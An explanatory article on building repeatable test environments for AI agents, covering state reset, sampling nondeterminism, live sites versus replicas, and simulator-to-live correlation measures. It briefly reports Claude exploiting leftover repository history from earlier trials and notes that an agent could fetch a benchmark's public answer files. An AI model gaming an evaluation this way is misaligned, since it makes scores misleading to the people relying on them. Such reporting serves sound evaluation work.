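# Reproducible Test Environments for AI Agents: State Reset, Fault Injection and Resource Limits in Simulated and Real Systems

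## What makes an agent test repeatable

An AI agent is a language model with a program that lets it use tools to take actions step by step, such as opening files, querying a database, clicking through a website or sending a message. Companies and researchers test agents by giving them tasks in a working computer environment and checking the result. Unlike a plain language model, an agent changes the environment it is tested in, so a second run may begin under different conditions from the first, and two scores that look comparable may come from two different tests. Engineers therefore build environments that they can return to a known state, fix the time, network access and computing resources that a run gets, and repeat each run many times. Some also cause errors on purpose to see how the agent handles them.

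### How a trial runs

Suppose an online shop's customer support agent has to refund order 1047, worth $48.75, and email the customer about it. The agent can use an orders database, a payment service and a mailbox. At the start, the database lists the order as paid, the payment service holds one charge of $48.75 and no refund, and the mailbox contains the customer's request and an empty sent folder. If the agent succeeds, the payment service holds exactly one refund of $48.75, the database lists the order as refunded, and the sent folder holds one message with the right address and amount. Every other order stays as it was.

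A trial is one attempt at this task from that starting state. The harness, which is the software around the model, loads the three services with their starting contents, gives the model a written task and a list of tools, and repeats a loop. As *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model receives the conversation so far, including every earlier tool result, and produces either text or a tool call. The harness executes the call and appends its output, and the model then receives the longer conversation. In the refund task, the first call would probably look up order 1047, and the next action depends on the record that comes back. The loop also needs a stopping rule. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, a trial ended when the agent called a "finish" tool or ran out of time, and a trial that ran out of time received no score.

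Scoring comes last, and it mostly concerns the state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a trial, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the shop's agent scores nothing for reporting a refund that the payment service has no record of. The guide advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Some tasks also require checking what the agent said. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations much like the refund task, the score depends on both the final database and the messages that the agent sent to the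 customer.

In a question-and-answer test, the model receives a question and returns text, and a grader compares the text with a key. Nothing the model writes can alter the question, and no stale record or slow payment service can make a right answer fail. For agents, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the tool interfaces and the initial state of the environment as part of the input, including the file layout and the contents of caches.

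If the refund task is run twice without restoring the services, the second trial begins with order 1047 already marked "refunded". An agent that pays again has now cost the shop $97.50. An agent that notices the earlier refund and stops has behaved well, but its result depends on the scoring code. It would fail a check for a new refund but pass a check that one refund exists. An agent that did nothing would also pass the second check, because the refund from the last trial is still recorded and the email is still in the sent folder.

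### The outcome as a function

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the score of a trial as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, whose value can change from one trial to the next. The form is right but coarse for anyone who has to build the test, because "environment" lumps together things that an engineer sets in different places: what the database contains, how the payment service responds, how much memory the machine has. For a fixed task, a finer version is

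Y = f(M, H, S₀, E, F, B, ε)

where Y is the score, M the model, H the harness with its scoring code, S₀ the starting state, E the behaviour of the environment, F the fault schedule, B the resource budget and ε chance. Two trials belong to the same test if they share everything except ε.

| Term | How two runs of the refund task could differ | What "same test" requires |
|---|---|---|
| M: model | The provider has updated the model; someone has changed a sampling setting | Same version, same settings |
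| H: harness | New wording in a tool description; a stricter scoring rule | Same code, prompts and software packages |
| S₀: starting state (order records, charges and refunds, mailbox, date) | An old refund or email is still there; the refund window has closed | The same contents before every trial |
| E: environment behaviour | The payment service answers more slowly, or in a new format | Same response to the same call in the same state, or the same odds of each response |
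| F: fault schedule | The tester makes the first refund call time out in one run only | Same errors at the same points, or none in any run |
| B: resource budget | Ten minutes in one run, five in the other | Same limits, and equally fast machines if the limit is in minutes |
| ε: chance | The model happens to word its plan differently | A fresh, independent draw in each trial |

Some of these are harder to keep constant than they look. A model can change while its name stays the same. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which describes common software for testing agents that use a web browser, lists silent updates by commercial providers among the things that spoil a comparison. The harness can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published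 research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. None of the 53-point gain came from the model, and Anthropic does not say how much came from the repairs and how much from the new harness.

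Starting state is the term that testers most easily define too narrowly. In the refund task, it obviously includes the order and the charge. It also includes login sessions, cached pages, any files left by an earlier trial and, if the shop accepts refunds for only 30 days, the date. Leftovers from earlier trials can also help the agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that previous trials had left in a code repository.

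*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of working websites that the tester hosts, including a shop and a discussion forum. It defines the environment by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations and a deterministic transition function T: S × A → S, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. For this to hold in the refund task, S has to include everything that affects a response, including the clock. Repeating a test is harder when the agent also talks to a customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the state in τ-bench as a database plus a user. The database tools respond deterministically, but a message to the user prompts a second language model, the user simulator, to make up a reply. Since the replies can differ between runs, repeating the test means using the same simulator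 with the same instructions, so that each reply has the same probability as before.

The budget makes results depend on the hardware. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes and set no limit on steps, because one step might read a small file and another might train a model. That is sensible, but an agent can do less in ten minutes on a slow machine than on a fast one. Memory limits can also change scores, and a resource shortage can make many trials fail together. Anthropic warns that such trials are no longer independent, which violates the requirement on ε. Twenty failures from one full disk are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

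### Same distribution, different transcripts

Even with M, H, S₀, E, F and B fixed, trials differ. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which ought to make it deterministic.

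Setting a model's temperature to 0 usually does not make its output repeatable on a shared server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which an open model received the same short prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The laboratory's engineers traced the difference to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds up numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends on that order. Question-and-answer tests have this noise too, but in an agent's trial a changed word can lead to a changed action, and from there to a different observation and a different plan.

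*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. It used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported issues in real software, and ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. Depending on the combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. One pair of trials at temperature 0 shows how identical runs can diverge. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one trial searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The trial that searched the directory produced a correct fix, while the other patched the wrong place and failed.

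Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues considered randomness in the agent a lesser concern because it is independent from trial to trial, and suggested that temperature 0 would remove most of it. Such noise does average out over many trials, unlike the effect of a silent model update. But in experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores varied at least as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings. For DeepSWE-preview in one of the harnesses, temperature 0 also cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who lowers the temperature to get cleaner data may be testing a weaker agent.

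So repeatability has to be a property of the distribution of scores. For a task with only pass and fail, that distribution comes down to one number, the probability of a pass:

p = P(Y = 1 | M, H, S₀, E, F, B)

The test is repeatable if p, the probability that the agent passes a trial, is the same next week as this week. Suppose the refund agent has p = 0.8. With ten trials a day, it could pass seven on Monday and nine on Tuesday by chance. If it passed 70% of 500 trials on Monday and 90% of 500 on Tuesday, something other than chance would have caused the difference.

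A single trial gives a poor estimate of p. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration five times, and in 42% of the configurations the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

Most tests don't need identical transcripts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure separately whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the path taken and in the resources used. Across 15 models, they found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The shop's agent might send the email before the refund in one trial and after it in the next, and both trials would pass a check of the end state. If the shop doesn't want customers to hear about a refund before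 the money has moved, the scoring code should check the order of events. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that many different transcripts can produce the same score, so a tight cluster of scores is evidence of a stable scorer, not of a deterministic agent.

### Repeatable, reproducible, representative

The word "repeatable" has a settled meaning in measurement. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) rules for labelling papers whose results have been checked, calls a result repeatable if the same team can obtain it "with stated precision" over multiple trials, using the same procedure and system under the same conditions. This definition suits agents well because it requires agreement only within a margin. A result is reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the same setup. Until 2020, ACM used "reproducible" for results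 obtained by a different team with a *different* setup. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM then swapped the labels "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences, so older computing papers may use the two terms the other way round. Neither definition covers whether a result is representative, which means that it gives some indication of how the agent will perform in real use. A test can have any one of these three properties without the others.

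*Repeatable only.* An engineer at the shop keeps the three services on one office computer, with a script that restores them before each trial. The pass rate stays the same month after month. No outsider has a copy of the setup. The database contains a single order, so the agent never has to pick the right customer out of several with the same surname. Any scoring mistakes also recur in every trial. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

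A test can be reproducible without being repeatable. The shop publishes an installer that sets up 200 toy orders, each with one refund task, but no way to reset them. Any team that installs it afresh and runs the tasks once gets a pass rate of about 80%. When the shop runs the tasks a second time on the same installation, it doesn't get that rate, because the refunds from the first run are still there. WebArena would have the same defect if testers didn't restore its servers between agents, a step that BrowserGym automates.

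A test can be representative without being repeatable. For one week, the shop lets the agent handle real refund requests and counts how many customers receive the right sum. This measures real use directly, but the agent's mistakes cost real money. Nobody can run that week again, and another team has no access to the shop. Tests on public websites are also hard to repeat, though less so, because site owners change layouts and content without notice and, as Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues point out, a site's default language can depend on the visitor's country.

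Making a test more repeatable can make it less realistic. A frozen database helps the engineer repeat the test, but real databases migrate and real services change their formats. Rabanser and colleagues argue that one run in a fixed environment reveals nothing about whether the agent would succeed tomorrow. Zhou and colleagues tried to achieve both repeatability and realism with WebArena. They host the websites themselves so that the content doesn't change, and fill them with data from real sites so that the tasks resemble real work. That resemblance is a reason to hope that scores will carry over to live sites, but confirming this requires a comparison with results from live sites.

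## Choosing between live systems and controlled copies

Testing the refund agent on the shop's live systems would be realistic, but mistakes would cost real money and nobody could repeat the trial exactly. The alternatives replace some or all of the live system with parts the tester controls. Each replacement makes the test easier to repeat but omits some of the live system's behavior.

### Six kinds of environment

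The table starts with the live service, where the tester controls least, and ends with environments that exist only for the test.

| Environment | What the tester can reset | What the tester can score | Main cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Only the agent's own browser or machine | Pages and replies that the agent saw | Blocked and outdated tasks, possible harm to real people | Purchases, messages and other steps too risky to test |
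| Live service with test accounts | Whatever the account holder can delete | Records that the account holder can see | Creating accounts and getting through login checks | Real customers and real money |
| Self-hosted real software | Everything | Everything, including the database | Servers, installation and realistic data | Current content, other users, the owner's latest updates |
| Replica, built by people or coding agents | Everything | Everything | Building and checking each site | Any function that nobody copied |
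| Recorded pages | Everything | The agent's answer or its next action | Making the recording | Any action outside the recording |
| Tools imitated by a language model | The conversation, plus any records that the harness keeps | The agent's calls; the end state only if the harness keeps one | A model call for every tool call | The service's real rules and errors |

A test account is a real account that no customer uses. Many payment companies also offer a test mode, in which a refund goes through the usual steps but no money moves. The tester can often create a fresh charge for each trial but can't erase the old ones, and the company can still change its software at any time. Logging in also causes problems. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop computer tasks, includes eight tasks that involve Google Drive. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends,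 most testers leave them out because of technical problems with Google accounts.

Self-hosting, the approach WebArena uses, lets testers run the real program, quirks included, on a server where they can inspect every record. This works only for software that outsiders may install, such as the code-sharing platform GitLab. It rules out Gmail, which only Google can run.

To test an agent on something like Gmail, the tester needs a replica, which is new software that imitates the original. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden et al., 2025) presents eleven replicas, including imitations of Gmail, Amazon and Uber, with 112 tasks. Each replica uses fixed prices, messages and dates and keeps its state in the browser's storage, so a script can compare the state before and after a trial. Testers can also make a replica run out of an item or respond slowly, which no live shop will do on request.

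Recorded pages take less work to set up, because the tester only has to save what a site sent to the browser and play it back. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that replay covers only the interactions that someone captured. If a recording shows an employee opening order 1047 from a list, an agent that searches for the customer's name instead may request a page that nobody saved. Testers can avoid this problem by asking for only one step at a time. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in Mind2Web, an early collection of 2,350 web tasks, where the agent predicts the next action on each saved page. Such a test can't show whether the agent would have recovered from a wrong click, because the next page is the same whatever the agent does.

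A language model can also simulate the tools. The harness sends each tool call and a description of the tool to a second model, which writes a plausible reply. This is a quick way to try an agent on a service that nobody has built yet. However, the replies may contradict each other unless the harness keeps records and supplies them with each call. For example, the model may confirm a refund of $48.75 and, three calls later, report that the payment service has no record of it.

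The closest evidence on this option concerns simulated users. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in the role of the user at 20 points in each of 20 tasks. Human annotators judged between 96% and 100% of the replies reasonable, depending on the model. But that user only has to answer questions from a short list of known facts, so the result doesn't guarantee that a model can simulate an orders database, which has to change correctly after every call.

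### What live testing costs

Tests on live websites lose tasks when sites block access and when tasks go out of date. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents replicas of 153 websites, gives recent figures for both. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Changes to sites had made 22% of the tasks out of date in WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Tasks can go out of date faster than that. Yuan and colleagues cite two earlier counts for Mind2Web, in which 12% of a sample had expired within one year and nearly half of the original tasks within two.

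Blocking also spoils comparisons between agents, because sites may block different agents on different tasks. *WebHarbor* compared three agents on Online-Mind2Web, but only 139 of the 300 tasks gave a valid result for all three. Of those, 128 were requests to look something up, so the comparison mostly tested finding information rather than the broader range of web use in the original sample.

The tester also has to decide how to count blocked tasks. If sites block 38% of the tasks and an agent completes 70% of the rest, it has completed 43% of the benchmark. WebHarbor leaves blocked trials out of its live scores, which makes sense for measuring how well an agent uses a website once it gets in. A customer who wanted the job done would care more about the 43%. A report on a live test should give both completion rates and the number of blocked tasks for each agent.

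Some teams test on live systems despite these problems. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small web-browsing models from Microsoft and how the team tests them on live sites. Before a test, the team updates tasks that depend on the date. It refreshed 270 tasks in its own benchmark, WebTailBench. Each trial runs in a browser hosted by Browserbase, whose service reduces blocking. The team then repeats only the blocked tasks in an ordinary browser. It runs each of its models three times and reports the average.

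Nobody is present to answer the agent's questions, so the harness always gives the same prepared reply, which tells the agent to continue without inventing information or crossing a "critical point". This is the team's term for an irreversible step, such as a payment. In the updated WebTailBench, an agent that stops at a critical point gets credit if it lacks the information it needs to continue.

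These steps reduce the noise, but they can't restore websites to the state they were in when earlier agents were tested. The team's largest model scored 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web, against 58.3% for OpenAI's Operator. The Operator score comes from a leaderboard, so the two agents were tested at different times, and some tasks had changed in between. Repeating blocked tasks is fair when a site blocks the browser because of its IP address, but an agent that clicks fast enough to trigger bot detection has arguably caused its own failure.

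Scoring is harder on live sites because the tester can't see the site's database. Awadallah and colleagues have language models judge live trials from evidence such as screenshots. On their six replicas, which include an email service and a calendar, a program lists every database row that changed during the trial, and a model judges whether those changes were right. They report fewer wrong verdicts with the second method. In the refund task, a screenshot showing "refund complete" would look the same whether the agent refunded the customer once or twice.

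### OSWorld and the live web

OSWorld combined a controlled machine with the live web, and its history shows how much upkeep live websites can require. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the benchmark in April 2024. Each trial gives the agent a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) running Linux and real programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome. One task asks for a copy of the last two slides in a presentation. The harness puts the files in place before the trial, and a scoring script checks the machine afterwards. Testers could therefore restore the desktop programs exactly, but some tasks sent the agent to real travel, shopping and car rental sites on the internet.

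OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing it. Fifteen months later, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) described about 300 problems reported by AI companies and other users. The site speedtest.net had dropped the export button that one task required, the rental company Budget had introduced a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out), and the NBA's site blocked visitors from some places. The harness also depended on a live service for its starting files, Google Drive, which temporarily stopped all downloads whenever demand rose too high.

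Besides problems that came from the web, the 300 included ambiguous instructions, scoring scripts that rejected correct work, and trials that began before a program had finished loading. The announcement doesn't give separate counts for these causes, so the total is better evidence of the upkeep that agent tests need in general than of the problems with live websites.

A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs. They sent some traffic through proxy servers, moved a ticket-buying task from SeatGeek to Ticketek, and rewrote scoring scripts that had relied on a page's exact code. They also labelled the tasks most likely to break again. XLANG Lab listed several things it would do differently, including building more controlled environments for tasks that outside changes can break.

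The repairs then introduced changes of their own. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the scoring and reworded tasks only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update had altered most of the task instructions, and that another 10% had changed since. About 10% of the 361 tasks Epoch AI reviewed still relied on live data, and about 10% had errors serious enough to make them invalid. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the scoring script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor redesigned the page, no agent could pass until someone corrected the script, and the next model's score would then rise without any gain in ability.

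Redesigned sites had changed the environment (E in the formula for a trial's score), and the repairs had changed the harness (H). Two OSWorld scores from different months could differ for either reason.

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, mostly uses web services that its developers control. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. The developers host 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Some are real software, such as GitLab. Most are replicas under new names, so that an agent that closes the "MailHub" tab doesn't go to the real Gmail instead. Before a trial, the harness loads each service's starting state from a structured text file, and afterwards the scoring code reads the final state and any files the agent uploaded. In ten of the tasks, a new email or chat message can arrive partway through and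 change what the agent has to do. A tester could also send a timed message to a test account on a live service, but with hosted services the harness can restore the starting state and repeat the event in every trial.

To keep scores from shifting, the developers also use fixed versions of the tasks, websites, harness code and machine images in each official release. They issue a new release when they make a correction, and compare scores only within one release.

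Agents in OSWorld 2.0 can still search and browse the open web. This is realistic, since an employee with an unfamiliar form would look things up, but search results can change between runs of the same release. Open access could also let agents cheat. Epoch AI pointed out that an agent in the original OSWorld could find the public test files online and download the expected result, though it knew of no case where one had.

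Hosting the services doesn't remove every defect either. OSWorld 2.0 used a model to label problems in 432 trials by four agents, and people then checked the labels. Between 31% and 43% of each agent's trials were labeled as having a possible mismatch between what the agent had done and what the environment or scoring code had recorded. The label covers suspicions as well as confirmed faults, so the real rate could be much lower. The labeled rate is still high enough to justify reading some of the failed trials before blaming the agent.

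### How developers build a replica

A full copy of Amazon would be impractical, so WebHarbor starts from a list of tasks and builds only the pages, records and functions those tasks need. A coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, does most of the work in five stages.

The agent opens the real site in a browser and records its pages, menus, addresses and images. It uses these to write a working website with a database, search, user accounts and forms. It then drafts 15 to 20 tasks that cover the site's main functions. At least two are deliberately ambiguous, so the agent under test has to ask which item the user means.

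In the third stage, the coding agent carries out every task in the browser. When it reaches a missing page or a form that doesn't save, it adds the missing part, resets the database and starts the task again. It repeats this until every task works from beginning to end.

The fourth stage removes shortcuts. If the search results display the answer, an agent can pass without opening the right page, so the coding agent moves the answer to where it is meant to be found. It also adds at least five near misses per task, items that each fail exactly one requirement. For the refund task, a near miss could be another $48.75 order from a different customer with the same surname. In the last stage, the coding agent freezes the contents of the database, including four test customers with past orders, and checks that a reset restores the starting file exactly.

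Coding agents miss defects that people notice quickly. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. In WebHarbor, human reviewers therefore compare each replica with the original and carry out every task. A replica goes through two or three rounds of review on average, each lasting one or two hours, which adds up to roughly 300 to 900 hours for 153 sites. The whole project took 57 volunteers about five months.

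Xie and colleagues tried to remove the human reviewers. In their system, one agent builds the replica and a second agent, which can't edit the code, tests a frozen version against evidence from the original site. Recorded model fees averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and all other computing costs. Of the 85 sites with construction records, 59 passed the project's checks, and 15 attempts ended because the original site blocked access. Bot detection therefore hinders copying a site as well as testing on it.

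Their records also show that a builder's own approval is unreliable. In 219 cases where the building agent had passed its own work, the second agent passed 56, failed 139 and couldn't complete 24 because it had limited access to the original. The two agents had often examined different versions or run different checks, and the researchers found concrete evidence of a defect in only 39 of the failures, so the true rate of missed defects is uncertain. Still, those 39 cases are enough reason to have someone other than the builder check a replica.

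A replica can look right but work badly. Xie and colleagues ran a blind review of 14 pages from five sites that both they and WebHarbor had copied. Their replicas looked closer to the original in 12 cases and tied in two, but they passed 19 of 30 planned functional tests, while WebHarbor's passed 23. The sample is small, but one result went against the researchers' own system. Function matters more for a task like the refund, because an accurate copy of the orders page is useless if the refund button doesn't change the database.

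Hidden dependencies on outside servers are another common fault. One weather site in their comparison, from the VeriEnv project, failed when the testers disconnected it from the internet because it fetched data from an external service. In another case, the building agent had reported no outside requests, but the second agent found pages loading images from outside servers. Running every task once with the network disconnected is an easy way to find such dependencies.

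WebForge, by Yuan and colleagues, uses four agents to create test websites that don't copy any particular site. The first plans a task, the second builds an invented website for it, the third repairs the site and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays, and the fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed that last check, which shows that a task has a working solution but not that its website resembles one a customer would use.

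Tasks that involve several services need replicas that work together. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* presents a simulated network that connects email, identity management, online shops and other applications, and lets the tester read and restore the state behind them. The refund task needs a smaller version of this. If the payment service normally notifies the orders database when the agent issues a refund, separate replicas would leave the order marked as paid.

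### What live tests can catch

Builders of replicas often remove the obstacles that make live tests unreliable. Garg and colleagues start every trial with the agent already logged in, and they deliberately left out CAPTCHAs and bot detection. WebHarbor replaces some interactive maps and live tickers with approximations or static versions. An agent booking a hotel on a live site will have to deal with all of these, and if it can't get past the login page, it can't book a room, however well it compares prices.

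Yuan and colleagues argue that clean environments overstate how robust agents are. Consistent with this, four agents scored 4 to 19 points higher on WebHarbor's replicas than on the same live sites. Developers can add some of the obstacles found on live sites: WebForge includes pop-ups, and WebHarbor requires agents to log in through the page. Bot detection is harder to imitate because the companies that run it keep their methods secret and change them.

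Changing content is also useful because developers now train agents on replicas as well as testing them there, so an agent may become too familiar with a fixed set of sites. A live site keeps producing new layouts and products without extra work by the tester. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, already passes 87% of WebHarbor's test tasks by scripted checks and 95% according to a judging agent, which leaves little room to tell the best agents apart. Controlled copies can still be hard, though. In June 2026, the best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

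Live services also involve real people, who misread messages, change their minds and complain. Public live benchmarks mostly avoid them. When Awadallah and colleagues collect training data on live sites, a separate model checks each question the agent asks its simulated user. If answering could lead to a real purchase, login, message or public post, the system halts the trial and discards it. This rule protects strangers, but it also removes the steps where a mistake would matter most. For example, a hotel-booking test on a live site may stop at the payment page, before the agent books anything.

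For those last steps, a replica can be the more complete test, since the agent can press "pay" and the scoring code can check the result. A company that runs its own service can also let the agent handle a small number of real cases while an employee approves every payment and message.

### A decision procedure for the refund task

The shop can choose a live system or a controlled copy separately for the orders database, the mailbox and the payment service by working through six questions.

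1. *Could a mistake reach someone outside the test?* It could, because the agent moves money and writes to customers. Development trials should therefore stay off the live system. An agent that only looked up delivery times could start there.

2. *Which parts can the shop run itself?* It can install a second copy of its orders software and fill it with invented customers. It can also run a real mail server that delivers only to test mailboxes. Both are real software, and the shop can inspect and restore every record.

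3. *What can stand in for the rest?* The payment service belongs to another company. If that company offers a test mode, a fresh $48.75 charge for each trial is enough for a few dozen trials. For thousands, the shop needs a replica, which can be small because the task uses only two functions: looking up a charge and refunding it. The shop should send the same calls to the replica and the test mode and compare the replies, including the refusal of a second refund on the same charge. Recorded replies won't do, since they can't keep track of what the agent has already refunded. A language model could play the payment service in an early demonstration, but the shop shouldn't count refunds with it.

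4. *Does the task need the open web?* It doesn't, so the shop can disconnect the machine from everything except the three services and the model. If the agent needs the refund policy, the shop can store a copy with the starting files.

5. *Has anyone other than the builder checked the copy?* A second employee should process the refund by hand, confirm that the order, payment and email records agree, and look for shortcuts, such as a database with only one order in it.

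6. *What will the agent meet at work that the copy leaves out?* The shop can add expired logins and slow replies to the copy. For the rest, employees can place a few real orders of their own and let the agent refund them, with a person approving each step. The shop should report those results separately, because ten supervised refunds to its own staff are too few to estimate a pass rate. They can still reveal a login check or a payment rule that nobody thought to copy.

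## Checking whether a controlled copy predicts real performance

The shop can use pass rates on a controlled copy to predict how many real refunds an agent would get right, for example to decide how many employees must stay available to correct mistakes. Or it may only want to know which of two agents is better. If every agent scores exactly 15 points too high on the copy, the scores are too high to use as predictions but still rank the agents correctly. The shop therefore needs to compare the scores with live results for the first purpose and the ordering with live results for the second. One agent is enough to show that the copy is too easy, but checking an ordering takes several.

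### Measures of agreement

Suppose the shop has tried three agents on both systems.

| Agent | Live score | Copy score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.72 | +0.17 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

Scores average 0.12 higher on the copy than on the real system, so the copy is too easy. B's copy score implies 28 failures in every hundred refunds, but B fails 45 on the real system.

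The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With Lᵢ for agent i's live score, Cᵢ for its copy score, and L̄ and C̄ for the averages, it is

r = Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)(Cᵢ − C̄) / √[Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)² × Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)²]

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.95. A value this high means that the shop could predict live scores well from copy scores once it had used some live results to fit a line relating the two. The scores themselves can still differ, because adding 0.2 to every copy score would leave r unchanged.

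The *Spearman rank correlation* is the same calculation applied to ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of agents and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks. The copy swaps A and B, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

That looks poor for a mistake between two agents only five points apart. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, raised this objection to Spearman: it ignores how much worse the wrongly preferred agent is. They also pointed out that Pearson can swing widely on small amounts of noise when all the agents perform similarly in reality. They proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) for SIMPLER, their set of simulated robot tests. For each pair of agents, the violation is

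Vᵢⱼ = |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| if the copy puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

The measure takes each agent's worst violation and averages over the agents:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ

A score of zero is perfect. In the example, A and B each have a worst violation of 0.05 and C has none, so the average is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.033. If B's live score were 0.45, ρ would still be 0.5, but the average violation would triple to 0.10. The shop would then lose 15 points of real performance by trusting the copy and choosing B.

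Li and colleagues tested six robot-control models on real robots and in SIMPLER, with tasks such as picking up a Coke can and opening a drawer. The average Pearson correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.92, and the average violation was 0.056. A common shortcut is to measure how closely a model reproduces the movements in recorded demonstrations. This did far worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and a violation of 0.375.

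SIMPLER is an approximate replica. Its developers pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and recolored the objects and the robot arm to match. Doing only part of this could make the simulator's predictions worse. In a test with three models on the drawer tasks, the violation was 0.087 without any matching and 0.050 with all of it, but 0.142 when the background and drawer matched and the arm didn't. The researchers suspect that an inconsistent scene disrupts the models more than a uniformly crude one.

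Good agreement for one set of agents may not carry over to the next. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five newer robot models on real hardware and in three simulators. For SIMPLER, the Spearman and Pearson correlations both averaged 0.40, and the violation was 0.128. REALM, a newer simulator, did better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, a Pearson correlation of 0.79 and a violation of 0.030. The robot and tasks differed from those in the 2024 experiment, and each model had only five real attempts per task and type of disturbance. The lower correlations for SIMPLER therefore don't prove that it has become less predictive, but they are a good reason to repeat the check when the agents change.

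### Replicas and live websites

Similarly, *WebHarbor* compares four web agents' scores on the live WebVoyager benchmark with their scores on replicas of the same sites.

| Agent | Live score (%) | Replica score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

All six pairs of agents are in the same order in the copy and the real system, so Spearman is 1 and the rank violation is 0. This is encouraging, but a copy that ranked the four agents at random would have a one in 24 chance of getting the right order. With six agents, the chance would be one in 720.

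The gaps between agents were very different on the live sites and the replicas. Qwen3-VL-235B beat GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the replicas. Scores can easily move by 1.7 points between identical runs, so a tester with only the replicas would have little reason to prefer either agent. GPT-5.1's lead over the smaller Qwen model was 3.3 points on the live sites and 11.9 on the replicas, so a large gap on the replicas doesn't guarantee a large one on the live web.

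Predicting the live scores is harder still. The replica scores are 10.9 points too high on average, but subtracting 10.9 from every score would leave GPT-5.1's about 8 points too high and Orchard-4B's more than 6 points too low. *WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the replica having no blocked pages or outdated content, but doesn't measure how much each factor affected each agent.

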